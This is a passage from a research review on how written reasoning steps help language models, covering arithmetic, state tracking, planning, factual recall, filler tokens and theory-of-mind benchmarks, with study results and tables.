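The best totals for reaching these four cells are 15, 20, 56 and 117. The last is 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56. A model can fill in the whole grid this way, and each new total depends only on the cells above and to the left.

For each problem size, Zhu and colleagues generated 100,000 examples, kept 10% for testing and trained on the rest. Models that answered directly began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, accuracy was almost perfect.

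They then removed the words from the multiplication steps. A line such as "3*1=3, digit 3, carry 0" became "3*1 3 0". Models trained on the shorter steps did about as well as those trained on the original steps, and sometimes better. The grid steps were already just the list of totals, so they had no words to remove.

Even the digits were unnecessary. Another version replaced each multiplication step with a single latent token, a position in the text that holds a list of numbers instead of a word. The list had ten entries for the possible digits and ten for the possible carries, with a 1 marking the right value in each group. Accuracy hardly changed on multiplication, but it fell by 9% on four-by-five grids, where the values are larger.

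These models were trained to put a specified value in each latent token, so they did not develop this way of storing values on their own. The result still shows that the model can use a stored value without any of the sentence around it.

The stored values could not be too far apart. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, so that the model wrote nine tokens instead of 25, the model sometimes had to do three rounds of comparing and adding between tokens. It still got most of the one- and two-digit values right, but almost none of the larger ones. This would be expected if each pass can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to store a result.

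### Changing a written number

A model might write correct intermediate values without using them to get its answer. To test this, Zhu and colleagues changed one number in the steps, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model uses the written number, its final answer should follow from the changed number.

In the product 8493 × 7, for instance, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59,471, the result of continuing with a carry of 4, instead of the correct 59,451.

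Out of 9,999 such changes to four-digit multiplications, 7,383 (74%) led to the predicted final answer. The success rate was higher on the grid task. The failures in multiplication were:

| What went wrong | Cases | Share of all changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut past the changed value | 1,291 | 12.9 |
| It added the partial products incorrectly | 767 | 7.7 |
| It assembled a partial product that didn't match the digits | 496 | 5.0 |
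| It copied a partial product incorrectly | 6 | 0.1 |
| Other | 56 | 0.6 |

The most informative failures are the shortcuts. In one case, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model then wrote the same partial product it would have written without the change. It had apparently learned to copy the number whenever the multiplier was 1. In such cases, the written digits and carries were not part of the computation's state, because no later step depended on them.

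The 74% may overstate how reliably an early change carries through to the answer. Some changes were to the line that gives the final result, where the model only had to copy the false number into its answer. These models had also been trained on tens of thousands of solutions in one fixed format, in which nearly every line follows from earlier ones. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to use its text as working memory, but a model that writes in its own words might do so less consistently.

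### Looking for the states inside the network

A model that tracks state properly should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) looked for this inside the network. A finite state automaton is a process with a fixed set of possible states, such as tracking objects through swaps.

Researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 124 million to 744 million parameters, on three tasks with 60 possible states each. The simplest was addition modulo 60, the hardest was combining rearrangements of five objects, and the third paired rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. With written steps, the model wrote the current state after each input, and it learned all three tasks almost perfectly on sequences with up to 100 times as many inputs as the model had layers.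 A transformer with pause tokens, which allow more processing but don't record the state, failed on the longer sequences.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on shortcuts. They trained the models on sequences that used only some of the possible inputs, then tested them on sequences that mixed all of them. A model that had memorised patterns in the inputs should have failed, but accuracy stayed perfect.

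To find where the network computes the next state, they copied one component's activity from a run on a different problem and measured how much the prediction changed. The largest changes came from components in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position separately. The last layer alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the model's support for the correct state.

There are 3,600 combinations of the 60 possible inputs and 60 possible previous states, and 60 of these combinations lead to each next state. Many neurons in the last layers responded mainly to the combinations for a single state. In the last layer, 90.0% of the neurons could be matched to a state this way. The criterion was lenient, and only 15.5% of them matched a state perfectly, but even the lenient score was about twelve times what a random neuron would get.

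Groups of neurons gave a cleaner result. For any two problems, let A and B be the sets of neurons that become active. The overlap between them is

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no neurons in common. Zhang and colleagues found overlaps close to 1 when two problems led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different ones. The network therefore represents the state itself, whichever inputs produced it.

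They also put false states into the written steps. A false state made almost no difference if it came before the most recent one. But when the most recent state was false, the model gave the correct next state only 1.7% of the time. In these tasks, two different states never lead to the same next state after the same input, so a model that continues from a false state must get the next state wrong. We would expect such a low score if the model relies on the last written state and ignores the earlier ones.

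After further training on steps with false states, the model's accuracy in that situation rose to 89.6%. Tests of the network's internal activity suggested that an earlier pass had already computed the correct state before the false one appeared in the text, and that the model had learned to look up that internal value in later passes instead. When the researchers blocked access to it, the correct next state almost disappeared from the network's activity.

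This complicates any test that alters the text. If the answer stays the same, the model may not need the altered value, or it may be getting the original value from elsewhere in the network. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the written steps don't store results than a changed answer is that they do.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on steps with some of the states randomly left out. It learned to compute up to three states in one pass, each appearing in a later layer than the one before. By contrast, He and colleagues' models failed when they had to write only every second result or fewer. Random gaps may be easier to learn because the training data still includes many single steps.

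### Longer problems and borrowed procedures

Writing the state down should make a long problem no harder per step than a short one. In practice, something else often breaks. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to 20 inputs and tested it on longer ones:

| Sequence length | Sequences with every state correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99.0 |
| 21 | 98.3 |
| 22 | 86.8 |
| 23 | 52.7 |
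| 24 | 24.0 |
| 25 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 0 |

Random errors at individual steps can't explain such a steep fall. A model that gets 99% of sequences right at length 20 errs on about one step in 2,000, so it should still get almost 99% right at length 25. A recurrent network, an older design that carries its state forward internally, scored 100% at every length. The transformer could store the state but had not learned to keep applying the rule beyond the lengths it was trained on.

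An older study, *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), found a similar weakness in three large commercial models: GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. It used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which an agent moves blocks one at a time to build the required stacks. The researchers gave the models worked examples with two or three blocks and then tested them on problems with up to 20.

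They concentrated on the easiest kind of problem, with all the blocks on the table and a single stack to build. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. These are GPT-4's results with prompts that range from general to specific:

| Prompt | Problems it should work for | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | Any | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 5.0 |
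| Examples that list the state before and after each action | Any formal planning problem | 6.9 |
| Examples that take every stack apart, then rebuild | Any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 |
| Examples that build a stack from blocks on the table | Only this kind of problem | 59.3 |

The third and fourth prompts used the same example problems. The third showed the model how to record the state and check that each action was allowed, but gave no method for choosing the actions. GPT-4 hardly improved, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 10.0% to 4.6%. The fourth prompt added a method, and accuracy rose to 51.3% for GPT-4 and 37.1% for each of the other two models. So tracking the state helped these models little unless they also had a method to follow.

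Stechly and colleagues emphasise that the gains were narrow and that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the improvement, but GPT-4's 51.3% with the general Blocksworld method doesn't fit that description. Their stronger finding is that accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. They conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a general procedure.

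Even a model with the right procedure would be less accurate on taller stacks. If it places each block correctly 95% of the time, it will get 86% of three-block stacks right but only 36% of 20-block stacks. Overall accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model made occasional mistakes that added up or never had the right procedure.

These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) still found that models lost track of the blocks while carrying out a plan, and that they often copied the style of worked examples without reaching a correct solution. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model had to free block b3. According to a summary of its reasoning, it traced the stack, listed the seven blocks on top of b3 and then had a plan for clearing them. The plan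 depends on that list, which is an intermediate result. But the summary leaves out most of the reasoning, so we can't tell from it how the model found the blocks.

### When a plan matters more than a calculation

Multiplication and simple stacking have known procedures, so a model that has learned them doesn't have to choose an approach. On harder problems, a model can fail by choosing a poor one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) using DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning-trained model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

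A second language model sorted the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, 20% were recalled facts or formulas, 16% were plans, and 14% were expressions of doubt or reviews of earlier work. The researchers then measured each sentence's importance in two ways.

In the first experiment, the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times per sentence. A sentence counted as important if the answers after it differed a lot from those just before it. Calculations ranked as the most important. This fits the results on multiplication, because a model that has to answer immediately can use only the values it already has.

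In the second, they let the model finish its reasoning. They went back to the point just before a sentence and had the model continue 100 times without it, keeping the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning. They compared the final answers with those from 100 runs that kept the original sentence. If S is the original sentence, T its replacement and A the final answer, the importance of S is

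D( p(A | T, where T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A | S) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found the same order in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three (110). Over the next few sentences, the chance of a correct final answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. It calculated the number as 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, identified the conflict with 20 and eventually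 found the mistake.

The two measures test different things. If the sentence that gives 419,430 is removed, a model that has already decided to convert to decimal will usually redo the calculation. Any particular sentence containing the value is therefore replaceable, even though the value itself is necessary. If the decision to convert is removed, the model may continue towards 20. So the answer can depend on a calculated value even when the sentence containing it has low importance on the second measure. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, the researchers never inserted a false number and made the model continue from it.

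The choice of problems also makes planning look more important. When the model solves a problem about half the time, a change of approach is a likely reason that some attempts succeed and others fail. On an easy problem with one obvious method, replacing a plan would probably make no difference. The estimates for calculations are also less certain, because the model tended to write the same calculation again, which left fewer runs to compare.

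Bogdan and colleagues also examined attention inside the network and found that some components attended strongly to a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and only weakly to calculations. But the researchers counted only attention from at least four sentences later, so they would miss a number used only in the next line, even if that line depended on it. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets.

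Calculations and decisions can influence each other too. In a problem about the digits on the pages of a book, the model calculated a difference of 187 − 98 = 89. That sentence made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark that the difference seemed large, and the remark in turn made several later checks more likely. Because the calculated value helped cause the doubt, crediting the checks to one kind of sentence alone would be misleading.

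### From synthetic tasks to ordinary problems

The best causal evidence that written steps store intermediate results comes from models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters on artificial tasks. Changing a written value usually changes what follows in the predicted way, and the network has recognisable representations of the state. But the researchers chose what the models would write and trained them on it. Zhu and colleagues avoided GSM8K and MATH because intermediate results are hard to identify in ordinary solutions. These experiments don't show that a large model uses every number in its own freely written reasoning.

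The evidence is less direct for larger models on ordinary problems. The GSM8K experiment covers models up to 70 billion parameters and shows that direct answers fail mainly at execution, but it doesn't show how the models use any particular step. The replacement experiments test individual sentences in freely written reasoning, but only on two models of moderate size and ten problems. In those solutions, calculated values, plans and changes of mind all affected the answer.

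The stored-results reading could cover this if plans count as state. The decision to convert to decimal fits the definition of state, since the model needs it for the next 20 sentences. But a model might choose an approach within a single pass and write it down only to keep to it, or the earlier written steps might help it choose a better approach. Only the second would be deliberation in the sense used here. Replacing the sentence changes the later reasoning in either case, so these experiments don't show which one occurs.

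## Factual recall and filler text: gains without steps to execute

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps considerably with factual questions that, unlike multiplication, block stacking and word problems, give a model nothing to work out. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. A model has either stored that year or not, so written steps should make little difference to such questions if they help mainly by holding results for later steps.

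### Reasoning switched on and off

The experiments used three models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so it has learned the same facts in both. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. The other half came from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The models had no documents or search tools.

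Gekhman and colleagues measured success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question n times and c of the answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets 3 of 100 answers right has a pass@1 of 3%, a pass@10 of 27% and a pass@100 of 100%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while high values of k show whether a model can produce the right answer at all, even if it rarely does.

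Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Some of this gain could be luck, since a question about a year has only a few dozen plausible answers, and a model that varies its guesses more will include the right one more often. Luck is less likely to explain the gain on EntityQuestions, because the researchers used only four kinds of question with many possible answers, such as the names of authors and spouses.

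SimpleQA-Verified also labels questions that need reasoning or several steps. If reasoning helped mainly by breaking questions into parts, it should improve accuracy more on these complex questions than on simple ones, but Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that it does. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain on complex questions could have been zero. But about 90% of the questions need only one step, so the complex group was small and the study could have missed a moderate difference.

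The gains don't depend on counting many samples. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared single answers with and without reasoning:

| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | Natural Questions (Google searches) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% | 25.9% → 80.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% | 71.6% → 85.8% |
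| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 64.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B gained 14.9 points on trivia, far more than the 2024 results on knowledge questions would lead us to expect, but it gained 55.0 points on mathematics. The other two models seem to have gained much less on mathematics, probably because they were still reasoning in the baseline. Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning off by making the model leave its reasoning block empty, but it could still write the steps in its answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to score 65.5% on competition problems without doing so.

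### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact only if the model has stored the fact but can't always produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to continue the text or answer a question about it, without reasoning. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. It counted as known if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two questions asked for the fact in its original direction (e.g. where the band Oasis played their first gig), and two asked for it in reverse (e.g. which band played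 its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Among reasoning-trained models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know directly. The table gives six of the models, with the last column calculated from the paper's full results:

| Model | How it reasons | Facts stored (%) | Facts known without reasoning (%) | Stored but unknown facts recovered by reasoning (%) |
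|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Trained | 98.1 | 72.4 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | Trained | 95.3 | 61.8 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained | 91.1 | 45.1 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 95.6 | 66.1 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 76.4 | 36.8 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompted | 42.9 | 10.5 | 11 |

The definitions make these failures look more common than they otherwise might. A model counts as having stored a fact after one success out of two, but as knowing it only after four out of four. A model that can name the venue but not the band therefore counts as failing to recall the fact. For 40% to 50% of the facts counted as unknown, the larger models failed only the reverse questions. The last column also excludes facts that a model knew without reasoning but no longer knew with it, so the net benefit is somewhat smaller.

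Calderon and colleagues think reasoning recovers facts mainly by helping a model reach those it has already stored. They also considered whether reasoning lets a model derive the fact from other facts. Reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that a model had not stored, which supports their view, though a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts it would need to derive it. Their third explanation was that reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by chance. That would not explain why most reasoning-trained models became more consistent, getting more of their eight answers to the same question right.

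The gains were also larger where recall was weaker. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

### "Let me think"

None of this explains how reasoning helps a model reach a stored fact. The added-computation reading offers the simplest answer. To test it, Gekhman and colleagues deleted Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, put in "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. These are the results for single answers:

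| What precedes the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The model might also do better in reasoning mode because its training favoured that mode. As a control, the researchers used "Let me think." only once, which keeps the model in reasoning mode but removes nearly all the extra tokens. The model did consistently better when the phrase was repeated, so length matters too. In its original reasoning on the Pennington example, the model only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. It gave the right year with repeated filler but a wrong one with a single copy.

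On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k improved as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched real reasoning.

For single answers, though, filler produced about three quarters of the full gain on SimpleQA-Verified and almost nine tenths on EntityQuestions. These shares are approximate because the figures for real reasoning leave out 25 questions from the first dataset and 39 from the second. Some of the improvement comes from the mode rather than the extra tokens. Even so, this is probably the best evidence for the added-computation explanation on ordinary questions. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to the facts the model states while reasoning, but they base this on pass@k over many samples. The single-answer results suggest a larger role for computation.

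### Recalled facts as cues

When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about these questions, it mostly listed possible answers, planned searches and recalled related facts, and it rarely worked through logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. They call this factual priming, after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to remember.

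They tested this by having a language model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts that only repeated the question and any statement that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question. They then gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with reasoning off or as a replacement for its reasoning with reasoning on.

Even with reasoning off, this short list of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. With reasoning on, it did even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched the model's full reasoning with far fewer tokens. To rule out the effect of extra length, the researchers replaced the facts with filler of the same length, which did considerably worse in both modes.

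The list could still reveal the answer, since the filter kept facts that mentioned it in another context. The researchers therefore made a stricter list without any fact that mentioned the correct answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler. So part of the original benefit may have come from seeing the answer in the list, but the other facts helped too. The list worked with reasoning off, so the model didn't need to weigh the possible answers in writing to benefit from the facts.

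Recalled facts can be false, and false ones tend to accompany wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a search-enabled model and compared reasoning that contained at least one false fact with reasoning that contained none:

| Dataset | Correct answers, all facts true (%) | Correct answers, at least one false fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

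Much of this gap could arise because harder questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. So the researchers also plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts do harm. But they estimated some of the rates from as few as ten answers, and random error in those estimates would pull the slope below 1 even if false facts had no effect.

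Their simulation of choosing among a model's answers to the same question gives a better comparison. Average accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 27.9% over all answers, 30.2% over those whose reasoning mentioned facts, and 31.3% over those whose facts were all true. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. So false facts do seem to matter when the question is the same, but far less than the first comparison suggests. Nobody inserted the false facts deliberately, so it isn't certain that they caused the wrong answers.

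### Filler on problems with several steps

Wei and colleagues (2022) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from filler text on calculation. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could be trained to use filler on tasks whose parts can be computed in parallel.

Some newer models benefit from filler text without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer fairly easy competition problems immediately after a row of numbers counting up to 300. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem five times instead had about the same effect. With full reasoning, the model solved 90.6% of these problems, so filler produced only about an eighth of the gain that full reasoning did.

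Many models gained nothing from filler. On generated arithmetic problems, it changed the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o by less than a point, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. In Sprague and colleagues' experiments, written steps had raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K by 37 points. If GPT-4o can't use filler in arithmetic, added processing alone probably doesn't explain that gain.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what happens inside the network during filler. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on four kinds of task, with dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. These are the accuracies without and with filler:

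| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add to it | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and find a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

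One system of equations includes bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, along with irrelevant variables, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. All the starting numbers are in the question, so the task involves no recall of facts. Accuracy on the task nearly doubled for both models, although neither could write down any intermediate results.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the model computed these values. This method translates the network's internal activity partway through a pass into the token it would predict at that point. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers correctly, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and their sum just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually detectable but the sum was missing, which suggests that it had recalled the numbers but failed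 to add them.

The lens can show that a value is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, the researchers also ran the model on pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different values, and copied the internal activity at the filler positions from the first problem to the second. If the model uses what it computed there, its answer to the second problem should move towards the answer to the first. On the systems of equations, the first problem's answer rose on average from 236th to 15th among all possible next tokens, over 409 pairs. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the first problem's answer in only 6.4%. Copying the activity therefore usually disrupted the computation without completely replacing it.

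On sums of two recalled numbers, the effect also depended on position. Copying only the 12 filler positions where the lens had detected the first number changed the rank 93% as much as copying the whole filler did. Copying the other 41 positions had much less effect.

Brauer and colleagues then compared filler with written steps on the systems of equations. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler therefore looks more like the usual single pass spread over more positions than like a written solution. This comparison rests on visual averages for one model and one task, and the researchers don't claim it proves the two methods differ.

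The gain from filler text fits the limit on depth. If the model computes a value in layer 30 at a filler position, later positions can use it only from layer 31 onwards. Filler therefore lets the network do more work in parallel but, unlike a written result, doesn't make the value available from the first layer.

This also makes the added-computation and stored-results readings harder to separate. The model did hold intermediate results during filler, but in the network's internal activity rather than in words. Problems like these need intermediate results either way, but DeepSeek V3 often didn't need to write them down for the short systems of equations.

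Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that the benefit of filler text varied with the model, task and type of filler. On one task, the benefit persisted even when the model could not attend to the question from the filler positions, so not every filler effect comes from processing the question at those positions.

### Why the 2024 results looked different

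In the 2024 experiments, knowledge questions gained only 4.2 points on average, and much of that gain came from questions involving equations. Several differences in method help explain why the newer results are larger.

Most of the older knowledge questions were multiple-choice, so the model could see the right answer and only had to recognise it. Calderon and colleagues asked about the same facts in both formats. In the open format, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder, and nine models did better on them. If a model can already recognise an answer that it can't produce, reasoning has less room to improve its multiple-choice score. This evidence is indirect. A firmer test would compare the gain from reasoning on the same facts in each format.

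The older experiments also relied on prompts, while most of the newer ones used reasoning-trained models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro store and directly recall similar shares of the facts, but GPT-4.1 recovered 34% of the unknown ones when prompted to reason in steps, while Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58% with trained reasoning. Prompting the Gemma models to reason made a correct answer more likely to appear at least once but made the models less consistent. The models differ in other ways too, so training may not be the only cause. Reasoning training also isn't enough by itself, since the smallest model in Ma and Hewitt's tests had it and gained less than a point on either set of factual questions.

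Training can also improve recall directly. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers, and its score with reasoning rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its reasoning became slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and did not look clearly better. Often the model mentioned the right answer sooner.

Counting many samples makes the benefit of reasoning look larger, but it explains less of the difference. Reasoning also raised single-answer accuracy by about 7 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 11 on EntityQuestions.

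Finally, the result depends on how much the model already reasons in the baseline. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models more time to reason about factual questions and found no consistent improvement for most of them. The model o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. More reasoning also led some models to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b gave false answers to about 25% more of the questions, and 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had declined with less reasoning.

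Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help, so their results don't conflict with the on/off experiments. A little reasoning may be enough to recall a stored fact, with more adding nothing. This would also explain why knowledge questions gained relatively little between low and high effort in Patel and colleagues' benchmark. Zhao and colleagues are right that reasoning can't add information a model doesn't have, but a model that has stored 95% of the facts and directly recalls 62% can still gain a lot.

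### Whether a recalled fact is an intermediate result

One way to defend the stored-results reading is to count recalled facts as intermediate results. Some clearly are, such as Paris in the question about the climate of France's capital. In another example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly after listing the kings in order, and also when it received only the list of the first nine with reasoning off. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, calls the list "a semantic warm-up", but the list also records how far the count has got, which is state in the ordinary sense. With filler in place of the list, the model named the seventh king, so it may have recalled the right dynasty but not the right position in it.

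Other recalled facts work differently. Ma and Hewitt suggest that a model may find it easier to recall Canberra as the capital of Australia after thinking about the country's major cities and about capitals built for the purpose. These facts make the answer more likely, but the model can't calculate the answer from them, and different facts might work just as well. If q is the question, r an intermediate result and f a fact that serves only as a cue, the difference is:

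- for an intermediate result, answer = g(q, r), where g is the remaining procedure;
- for a cue, P(correct answer | q, f) > P(correct answer | q).

Errors in calculation steps and in recall cues should also have different effects. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carried digit, the model usually reached the wrong product that digit implied. A false cue doesn't imply any particular wrong answer, and models often answered correctly despite one. To test this properly, researchers would have to insert chosen false facts and see whether the answers change predictably.

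If cues count as intermediate results, the stored-results reading can explain factual priming, but it no longer predicts much. The argument from the pattern assumes that tasks without dependent steps should gain little. Under the wider definition, any text that helps because of what it says would count as a stored result, so a gain on almost any task would confirm the reading. The definition would also no longer explain why accuracy without written steps falls as a problem needs more calculations. It still would not explain the gains from "Let me think.", which contains no facts.

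It is better to keep the narrower definition and accept that written text can also help a model recall facts. The conclusion drawn from the pattern, that the steps work by supplying intermediate results and state, is then too general. It may still hold for long calculations, where filler recovers little of the gain, but it does not hold for simple factual questions.

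## Judgement tasks: small gains, losses and changed decisions

Questions about what a colleague believes, how a friend feels or whether to admit an awkward truth are a natural test of the deliberation reading. When such a question has an agreed right answer, researchers can measure the effect of written steps as a gain or loss in accuracy. Many moral and social choices have no agreed answer, so researchers have to compare the decisions made with and without the steps. If a decision changes, the cause may be the instruction to reason rather than the content of the steps.

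### What other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. In HiToM, characters move an object between containers and sometimes deceive each other. The model might have to say where Emma thinks Owen thinks the pumpkin is, and questions can involve up to four such layers of belief. ToMATO's questions are about the mental states of people in a conversation. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, with questions such as why one child smiles at another in a playground.

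Here are the accuracies without and with trained reasoning, in percent:

| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

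Reasoning helped a little on ToMBench and hurt a little on ToMATO in every row. On HiToM the changes were large but went in both directions.

HiToM should suit written steps, because answering requires tracking where the object is and who saw each move. Chain-of-thought prompting raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's, with its reasoning mode off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. Yet some reasoning-trained models did badly, which Gong and colleagues blame on overlong thinking. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest.

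However, they also limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens. At four to five characters per token, that is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of the long wrong answers may have been cut off. Consistent with this, when they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, well above its score in either mode. The HiToM losses are therefore weak evidence that longer deliberation makes a model worse at understanding people. The ToMATO losses are harder to dismiss, because a limit of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its score without reasoning.

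Whether reasoning helped also depended on the answer format. On HiToM, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.7% to 48.1% with multiple-choice options, but raised it from 51.0% to 62.9% without them. Gong and colleagues found that models shown the options often looked for a justification for each one instead of working through the story.

Average accuracy can also change little even when many answers change. On HiToM's hardest questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. Reasoning therefore changed the outcome on 88 questions, for a net gain of 10 correct answers.

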